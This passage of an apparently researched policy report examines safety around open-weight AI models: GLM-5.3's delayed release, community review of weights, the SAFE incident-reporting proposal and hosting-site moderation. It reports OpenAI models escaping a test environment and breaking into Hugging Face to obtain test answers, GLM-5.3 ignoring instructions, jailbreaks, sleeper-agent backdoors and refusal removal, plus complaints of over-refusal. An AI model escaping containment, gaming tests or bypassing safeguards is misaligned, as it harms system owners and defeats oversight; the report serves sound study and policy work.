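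About 2 percent of the flaws were therefore public ten days before the weights were due. These totals do not show how many flaws the maintainers had repaired, since a flaw can stay under embargo after a repair exists. Each project had an average of nine flaws to repair, and some maintainers are volunteers.

Security teams differ in how long they keep a flaw secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email to an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that the large projects Stanley helps to coordinate allow at most 90 days, but that their procedures were still "bursting at the seams" from the number of new reports. In the same discussion, Dahlman (2026) gave a maximum of 14 days for flaws reported to that community's lists. Z.ai's delay was also about 14 days, a period that suits one urgent flaw better than thousands at once.

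A larger programme's record suggests that even 90 days would not have been enough. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws that the company had reported to 680 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. It may not know about every repair, and it reported some of the flaws only recently. But if maintainers repaired Z.ai's flaws at a similar rate, most were still unrepaired when the weights were released.

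AI may also be making embargoes less useful. Coopersmith (2026), writing on the same mailing list, quoted Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw found with a language model. If so, secrecy protects very little, and maintainers may as well discuss the repair in public. Coopersmith noted that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet address servers seemed to agree. This weakens the case for long private repair periods, but it is also a reason to hold back weights, since fewer people can rediscover a flaw while the strongest tools are supervised.

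Repairing all 2,436 flaws on the list would still leave others that the model could find. A short delay is better used to deal with the few most dangerous flaws and warn security teams about the attacks to expect.

### Who gets early access

Z.ai chose its own partners. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56 percent of the flaws in the register, according to noze.

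All the partners that ChinaTechNews names are Chinese, but the affected software includes Android, Windows and macOS, and the people who have to fix it mostly work outside China. They could act on a partner's report but could not use the partners' access to look for related flaws or check that a repair worked. Z.ai did announce a programme, Open Source Shield, that offers audits and model access to selected open-source projects.

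Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a similar bias in the other direction. It gives vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos models, and Baptista and Chen describe its members as a consortium of Western companies. In both programmes the developer decides whom to trust, and a security firm that gets early access gains an advantage over its competitors. A bank or hospital in a third country may be unable to join either. Developers could make their selections easier to defend by publishing their criteria and starting with the maintainers of the most widely used software, wherever they live.

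### Did the delay change the weights?

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so private copies run without the screening and monitoring. The plan to reserve sensitive functions for verified users does not apply to private copies either. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

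KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card gives the same scores for CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym that Z.ai had announced on 14 August. Z.ai may not have repeated the tests, but the figures don't suggest that it reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's by removing security material from the training, which would be hard to do well in two weeks.

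The model may refuse too many innocent requests and still give way to someone who knows how to ask. On its download page, a user called GrizzlyBear5678 complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that its caution sometimes got in the way of ordinary work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, found that simple tricks got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts.

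Z.ai says it strengthened the safeguards, but this is hard for outsiders to check unless the company publishes the model's refusal rates and hacking scores from before and after the delay.

### What testers found after the release

The main outside assessments came out after the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own report, published on 29 September, they concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do, though the model could also help defenders. The French AI news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the smaller Flash version built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Copies without restrictions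 were already circulating online.

Two more assessments appeared in October. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which companies would want to know before giving it access to their systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

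Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when customers and governments see a cheap open rival as dangerous. Its finding about GLM-5.3's hacking ability is still credible, because Irregular and two government institutes obtained results that support it. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues say the tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude, but Anthropic chose the tricks and was testing its own product. OpenAI also sells closed models, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already warned on 17 August about open models with hacking skills near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

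Z.ai has a commercial interest because it sells access to GLM-5.3, and a long list of discovered flaws is good advertising for a security tool. During the delay, people who wanted the model had to use a hosted service instead of their own machines. In October, MIT Technology Review described the wider dispute as a public fight with substantial commercial interests at stake, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also reported that many experts favour staged release, in which developers make models more open as they establish that the models are safe.

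Some observers thought the warnings were exaggerated. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release. He thought that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. A wave of serious flaw disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his position but admitted he was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" might be the wrong word for the disruption ahead.

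Neither the quiet month nor Black October settles the argument. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. A surge in disclosures can mean defenders are searching harder, and it does not show which model anyone used. Lambert also gives an example of why a flaw does not by itself cause harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

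### Early access without a promised release

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic never promised to publish the model's weights, so it can extend the programme, tighten it or expel a member at any time. Members had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Glasswing and the release of the weights of GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. That was roughly ten times as long as Z.ai's delay allowed.

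The drawback is that everyone else still depends on Anthropic's decisions. Z.ai argued at its launch that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools as much as large companies do. KIberblick mentions a maintainer whose commercial AI model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. A model running on a private machine would avoid this problem.

### When a competitor does not wait

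A delay protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 about ten days after unveiling it, and UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the meantime. Z.ai's safety delay was at most a few days longer than Moonshot's normal launch schedule.

Z.ai could have waited longer without being overtaken immediately, because its model was well ahead of K3 at building attacks. A 90-day embargo starting on the day of the announcement would have ended on 12 November. By then people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. The longer delay would have given defenders at most about ten more weeks, and Z.ai would have lost those weeks of downloads and attention to its competitors.

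The right delay before full release depends on what repairs remain and how soon a similar model will be public. If a rival is about to release one, a long delay hurts the careful developer a lot and protects almost nobody. A few more weeks can be worthwhile if the model is far ahead of other open ones and defenders use the time. A developer could announce a minimum period and extend it if testers find that the model is more dangerous than expected or that critical flaws remain unfixed.

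Defenders still get most of their time to prepare from the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured between closed and open models. If open developers agreed on a minimum delay, defenders would have a little more time and developers would lose less by waiting. The agreement would have to include the leading Chinese companies, since they are the most likely to release models before the delay is over.

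## Does community review find and fix problems?

Extra time before a release helps only if people use it to find and fix flaws. Supporters of open AI argue that a large community of outsiders does this better than one company can. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) bases this claim on open-source software, where anyone can inspect a program, find its flaws and help fix them. Outsiders have found and fixed flaws in AI training data and in the software around models. They have also found many flaws in model weights, but fixes rarely reach the copies people already have.

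### Four steps from a flaw to a fix

The best-known statement of the idea that community review finds flaws is the programmer Eric Raymond's line from the 1990s, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Review protects people only if someone looks for a flaw, finds it, and reports it to a person who can act on it, and the fix then reaches users. Each of these steps is harder for open-weight models than for software.

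| Step | Open-source software | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | Popular projects attract reviewers, but many small ones depend on one or two volunteers | The leading models attract many researchers, while most of the others get little attention |
| They find the flaw | A programmer can read the code and point to the faulty line | Nobody can read a fault directly from the numbers, so testers have to guess which inputs will reveal it |
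| They report it to someone who can act | Most large projects have a maintainer and a private reporting channel | The developer, an adapter or a deployer may be responsible, and few have a channel for faults in behaviour |
| The fix reaches users | Update systems deliver corrected versions, often automatically | The developer can publish new weights, but old copies and derivative models keep the fault |

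Even in software, finding a problem can depend heavily on luck, as the March 2024 discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, shows. Someone using the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions in late 2021, and after roughly a year the overstretched volunteer who ran the project shared control of it. In February 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let an attacker take over affected machines remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning. Linux distributors withdrew the bad versions within days, before they had reached most users.

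Freund found the harmful code in XZ Utils while measuring performance, not during a security review. Jia Tan had put the code in compressed test files, which reviewers do not normally read. But once Freund was suspicious, the open code made it possible to work out what was happening, and distributors could quickly replace the faulty versions. Model weights are more like those test files than like readable code, and no update system exists to replace them.

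### Why weights are hard to review

There are too many models for anyone to check them all. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of generative models on Hugging Face rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. Many are altered copies of a few popular models, and a review of an original may not apply to its copies.

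Reviewers who examine a model may still miss a problem. François and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which the French company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J to give false information. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Its score on a standard test was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's, so a reviewer would have had to ask about the Moon landing to discover the change.

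A deliberate attacker could make the fault even harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only a competent programming model. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers had proved that an attacker can give some simple kinds of model a backdoor that no practical test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof does not cover today's large language models, but it shows that publishing a model's weights is no general guarantee that hidden backdoors will be found.

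Repairing weights is also less precise than repairing code. A programmer can often fix code by changing a few lines and checking the effect, but fixing a model usually requires further training, which may change other behaviour. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version then has to repeat that work on the new one or keep using the faulty model.

The file that holds the weights is easier to secure, because this is an ordinary software problem. Older file formats could contain a program that ran as soon as someone opened the model. Hugging Face developed a format called Safetensors that stores the weights without any program, though a model stored this way can still give dangerous answers. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid an outside security firm to audit the format, and the developers fixed the minor problems it found. Hugging Face later made Safetensors the default in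 its main software library, so it reached users who had never heard of the problem.

### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known success of outside review concerned training data. In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that appeared to lead to child sexual abuse material.

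François and colleagues point out that abuse images are illegal to possess or share in many jurisdictions, which makes testing unusually difficult. Volunteers therefore could not simply have browsed the dataset to find them. Thiel used LAION's own ratings to pick out images likely to be unsafe, then compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle the material, helped confirm the results.

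LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. It also gave people with older copies a way to find and delete the same links.

Outsiders could not have done this audit on a closed developer's private training data, which might contain similar material. But openness did not lead to a quick audit. The dataset had been public for 21 months, and Abeba Birhane and other researchers had described pornographic and violent images in a smaller LAION dataset in 2021. The audit happened because a specialist group had the expertise, legal contacts and time.

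The fix was also incomplete, because deleting a link from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from the image. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added protections, but copies remained in circulation. Dataset review is therefore most useful before training. François and colleagues say that the open-source community still lacks the tools and expertise to filter abuse material from image datasets, so the next such problem could easily go unnoticed too.

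### Research that needed the weights

Safety researchers have made important discoveries using open weights, though these have not always made open models safer. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed an automatic method for finding odd-looking strings of text that make a model obey harmful requests. The method calculates how each small change to the prompt affects the model's answer, which requires access to the weights. The researchers ran it on Vicuna, an open model, and found that many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and occasionally on Anthropic's Claude.

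Researchers with open access to one model had thus found a weakness in several closed ones. They told the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google could block the known strings on their servers for every user at once, but nobody could do the same for private copies of Vicuna, so users of closed models benefited most from the research.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and other researchers studied 13 open models and identified the internal pattern that refusals depend on. The discovery helps researchers understand why refusals are fragile and might help them design something better. It also gave people a way to remove refusals with little compute and no fine-tuning, and many altered models now use it. Outsiders had found and publicized a serious flaw, but nobody had a fix to distribute.

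Open weights also make it easier to test safety tools. François and colleagues explain that some standard measures of a filter's performance require the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which services such as GPT-4's did not give developers. They also cite Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's tools for breaking the internal signals of its open Gemma models into parts that people can interpret. Publishing the tools along with the weights let researchers with little computing power start studying the models straight away.

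### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face's internal network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered through a malicious dataset, took some login credentials and reached several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models or datasets on the public site. Fortune (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first real examples of a fully autonomous AI hack.

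Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in, but its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. They first gave the records to leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It says this took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

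At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The defenders relied on an open model, while the attack came from a closed developer's models, which a ban on open weights would not have stopped.

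Supporters of open models have slightly overstated how much these models helped Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, and the Linux Foundation says that Hugging Face could analyse and repair the damage only because it had access to open models. Hugging Face itself says only that GLM-5.2 reconstructed what had happened, and describes the repair as closing the entry points, rebuilding affected machines and replacing credentials. The investigation might still have been possible without the model, but it would probably have been slower, which is dangerous when the attacker works at machine speed.

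Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It recommends that defenders choose a capable model and test it on their own machines before they need it. Closed providers could partly solve the problem by giving verified security teams less restrictive access, although the teams would still have to send sensitive records to another company. Smaller organisations may struggle with either approach. A reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether a model with 27 billion weights would be good enough for victims without expensive hardware. The account cannot settle this because it covers a single incident, investigated with a model almost thirty times that size.

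The case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders, but weak evidence that community review prevents attacks. Hugging Face is central to the open AI community, yet its data-processing system still had the flaws that OpenAI's models exploited.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face published its account. The alliance aims to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. SiliconANGLE reported that it grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 in its first eight days. In September it moved under the Linux Foundation. *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) describes the move as an attempt to give the alliance a neutral home.

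Members have contributed working software. SiliconANGLE lists Garak, an NVIDIA program that scans language models for weaknesses, and PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for testing how AI systems can be misused. Uber supplied a system that reconstructs the chain of events behind an agent's actions, and already uses it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. NVIDIA also released OpenShell, which limits what an agent can see and do.

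These tools are useful, but some of them, such as Garak and PyRIT, had been public for years before the alliance formed. The alliance has so far collected and promoted existing work at least as much as it has created anything new. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, raised a different concern about openly contributed code, asking, "how do you validate that?" Digital signatures can show who supplied a program and that nobody has altered it since, but they don't help if the supplier is the attacker, as happened with XZ Utils.

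Most of the tools protect the software around a model. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* explains this choice by noting that an agent's security also depends on its permissions, its identity and the controls that can stop it. This makes sense for a company running its own agents, but a criminal with a private copy of the model can leave out all of these controls, just as they can leave out ordinary filters.

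SiliconANGLE noted in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance. NVIDIA's list of inaugural partners also omits Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which make the open models that have caused most of the concern. The alliance can help its members defend themselves, but it has little influence over the companies whose future models they may have to defend against.

### SAFE, a plan for sharing incidents

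The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and turn them into advice for everyone. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft proposal, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced on 4 August.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. A developer would still have to report an incident if its model had believed it was in a simulation. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

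| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish the preliminary facts, where security and the law allow |
| 90 days | Report on the progress of repairs |

Members would keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the versions of the model and safeguards involved. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies. For agents that stray into real systems, the draft suggests blocking internet access by default, listing the targets an agent may access, and stopping it automatically when its permissions are unclear. SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules. Deployers can install these like other software, so they are much more likely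 to reach users than a change to the weights.

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots send that system confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE has no equivalent protection, Axios reported. A company that admits its agent broke into a customer's network might be giving evidence to that customer's lawyers. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Their willingness will be easier to judge once a company has to decide whether to report an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about.

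Justin Boitano, also of NVIDIA, compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. In aviation, recorders mainly serve official accident investigators, who have legal power to obtain evidence. SAFE would instead depend on its members to hand over evidence, and government agencies could take part only as observers without control.

A company that runs an open model can keep records and report what happened, but the model's developer never sees its records, and a private user has no reason to keep any. SAFE would therefore receive reports mostly from organisations that made mistakes when deploying a model, and very few from people who misused one deliberately.

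SAFE is still a proposal. The alliance's website listed it as a request for comments in September 2026, and neither the alliance nor the Linux Foundation appears to have announced a final version or a first report since then. Companies outside the alliance have their own arrangements. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls for timely warnings to the people who need them. OpenAI also announced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September, along with six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). If the alliance and these companies do not exchange reports, a hospital that runs GLM-5.2 may not learn from an incident at OpenAI.

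### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Flaw reports can prevent incidents, while incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Software security has long-established rules for handling flaw reports, such as embargoes. AI developers often have a similar process for reports about break-ins to their servers, but not for reports that a model gives dangerous advice.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than thirty other researchers, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. It also asks developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Finally, it proposes a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

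This last proposal is especially relevant to open weights because the developer of a base model may not know who has adapted it. The Linux Foundation concedes that altered versions can be hard to trace. A central register could alert adapters and hosting sites as well as the original developer. Researchers who work on private copies need less protection from bans, since nobody can cut off their access, but they may still face legal threats if a licence restricts testing.

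Publishing a flaw also carries more risk when there is no fix. A software embargo ends when users can install the fix. Old copies of open weights may never be fixed, so a detailed report can help attackers indefinitely. Researchers could describe the flaw publicly in general terms and give the working method only to developers and trusted testers. This would slow some useful research and protect people only until someone else found the same method.

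### Shared filters and the Columbia agenda

Community work can also help honest deployers avoid accidents. François and colleagues note that most closed services include some filters, while people who build on open models have to find and connect their own. They describe a growing number of tools that duplicate one another and often do not work together, which adds to the work of making a system safe.

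The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after a working group had prepared for six weeks. They agreed on five priorities: more involvement of affected communities, filters that can adapt to new problems, shared safety infrastructure, stronger safeguards for agents, and broader lists of harms. They also found that there were too few safety tests for images and for languages other than English. The meeting produced a research agenda and a map of existing tools, and its recommendations informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

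ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that works on the shared infrastructure, launched at that summit to provide free safety tools for online services. Juliet Shen, a ROOST staff member, co-wrote the Columbia paper. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight filter models it had developed with ROOST's help.

An ordinary filter learns from thousands of labelled examples, and its owner usually has to retrain it when the rules change. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the operator's written policy with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. A games forum could ban or allow discussion of cheating by editing a paragraph of its policy. The operator can also read the model's reasoning to see why it blocked something.

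OpenAI acknowledged that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than its models, and that the models take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large service. The models are most useful to small deployers who have no labelled examples or whose rules change often. ROOST set up a community where outside users could test the models, compare results and suggest improvements.

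### Who pays, and who can make a developer act

AI companies pay for much of the work that is supposed to check AI. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million in March to improve the security of open-source software. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) introduced Akrites, which provides a shared response team and a single process for disclosing flaws in critical open software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined Akrites but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance a month later.

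The grants are small compared with the repair work needed. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by November 2026. Spending the whole $12.5 million on repairing those would provide about $2,500 for each and leave nothing for flaws that other companies found.

Companies also support research by giving away access. Thinking Machines offers grants for research using Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The grants, which started at $5,000 in 2025, help academics who lack computing power and bring the company users. ROOST raised more than $27 million for its first four years from foundations and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Mozilla and Columbia paid for the San Francisco meeting, and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral took part.

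This influences which problems get attention, though it doesn't make the results wrong. NVIDIA sells the processors that open models run on, and the alliance it founded also campaigns against broad restrictions on those models. The alliance concentrates on cybersecurity, where its members have products to sell and networks to protect. The Columbia meeting focused on unintentional harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left attacks by capable adversaries and most work on pretraining for later. François and colleagues admit that the lists of harms they used probably give too much weight to the views of AI developers. As a result, these programmes do little about biological weapons. The most durable known safeguard against that danger is data filtering, which has to happen in pretraining.

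More independent funding would help most with the first of the four steps. Volunteers tend to examine famous models and interesting problems. Someone has to be paid to check the less popular models that schools or clinics use, test in neglected languages, and ask developers months later whether they have fixed a fault.

None of these bodies can compel a developer to act. ROOST can offer a filter, and a researcher can send a flaw report, but the developer may ignore both. SAFE's members could agree to binding rules among themselves, but a company that disliked them could leave or never join. Publicity sometimes works, as it did with LAION, a small non-profit with a reputation to protect and a dataset it could withdraw. It works less well on someone who publishes an adapter anonymously, or on a developer whose customers don't care.

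Reporting systems in other industries often combine voluntary and compulsory parts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers thresholds for compulsory reporting, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early, together with compulsory near-miss reports and independent investigations of serious incidents.

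GovAI uses the Hugging Face break-in to show gaps in oversight. Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other developers. The public first heard of the attack from the victim.

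## What can hosting sites and licences do after release?

A hosting site can hide a harmful model, limit who may download it, or delete it, because the files are on its own servers. A developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses of the model and of any copies people make. Both measures mainly affect people who want to follow the rules or who depend on the convenience of a large site. After one site banned image models of real people in 2025, users moved thousands of the models to another site within about two months.

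### Hugging Face's rules

Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. NVIDIA agreed in September to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. No staff could examine that many models by hand, so the site relies on written rules, automatic scans and reports from users.

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without the subject's consent. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, adds that users must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material. This makes the uploader responsible first, who knows the most about the model but may also be the person the rule is meant to stop.

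Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, and the report opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to the site's *Moderation* page. Staff can then ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, add an adult-content tag, remove the model, or close the account, according to the policy text quoted by ConductAtlas. In one case, *Illegal or restricted content*, the Hugging Face staff account no-mad told the owners of an image tool that staff had flagged it because of pictures in its gallery. The owners could get it back by removing the pictures or adding guardrails. This approach works well with a careless uploader who wants to keep the page.

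A woman who publicly reports a model of herself may draw attention to it. Hugging Face also accepts private reports, but in a July 2026 letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan still had to ask how a person shown in such images could notify the company. She also asked how many tools it had removed. Without that number, outsiders can count the harmful models they find but not the ones moderators have already removed.

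Uploaders can also "gate" a model, requiring people to log in and accept conditions before downloading it. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on the site, shows a stricter version in which someone reviews each request by hand. Gating discourages casual users and gives the uploader a record of who asked, but it cannot control what approved users do with the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted them on a public forum.

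Documentation is a weaker tool because uploaders can leave much of it out. Each model has a page, called a model card, with space for its licence, the model it came from and its training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the field provided. When the field is blank, deployers have no declared datasets to check, though the omission is not a sign of wrongdoing.

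### Malicious files

Most model files that can run malware when opened use pickle, an older Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add harmful ones. Safetensors files avoid this danger.

Hugging Face bans malicious code and scans uploads for it. One type of scan lists the functions that a pickle file would call and warns users about suspicious ones. In April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans the site's models, reported that it had checked 1.4 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 models. Many of these may be false alarms, because harmless older files can also call functions that scanners flag.

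Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two on Hugging Face. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and deliberately broken them partway through. The scanner stopped with an error, but a computer that opened one of the files ran the malicious instructions at the start before it reached the broken part. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report and improved the scanner.

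Scans and safe formats are among a hosting site's most effective measures because the person downloading the file wants the protection. The site's rules are less effective against someone looking for a model that makes abusive images, who will work around them.

### Image models of real people

Hosting sites distribute many of the models that people use to make fake sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to produce pictures of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent depicted women.

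Most of these models are small add-ons made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights to adjust an image model's output and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone could make an add-on for a particular person with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The researchers identified the models from their names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any pictures, so the count does not measure how many people used the models to make sexual images. Many descriptions advertised this use, although Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people. The count also excludes models that people share privately.

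Civitai restricted content depicting real people when its ability to take payments was at risk. Under pressure from payment processors, it first stopped paying for this content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned the content altogether, including harmless pictures. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same financial reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

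Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Users had already begun organising to save them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Their new names didn't indicate what they did, and people found them through an index on a separate website. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported months later that much of the collection was still there and that the most active uploaders still had their accounts. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it.

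Hugging Face could probably have blocked many of these copies. The Zurich researchers' list included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A site can compare the hashes of new uploads with such a list. Changing even a tiny part of a file changes its hash, so a determined uploader could avoid the check. But the users' own index also used hashes, which suggests that many of the files were unaltered.

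The ban still made the models harder to get. The copies 404 Media traced amount to about a tenth of the deleted models, though others may have survived elsewhere. Someone browsing Civitai would no longer come across a model of an acquaintance or an actress by chance. No study seems to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result, and the ban did not affect models already on users' computers.

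### Tools that run on Hugging Face's own computers

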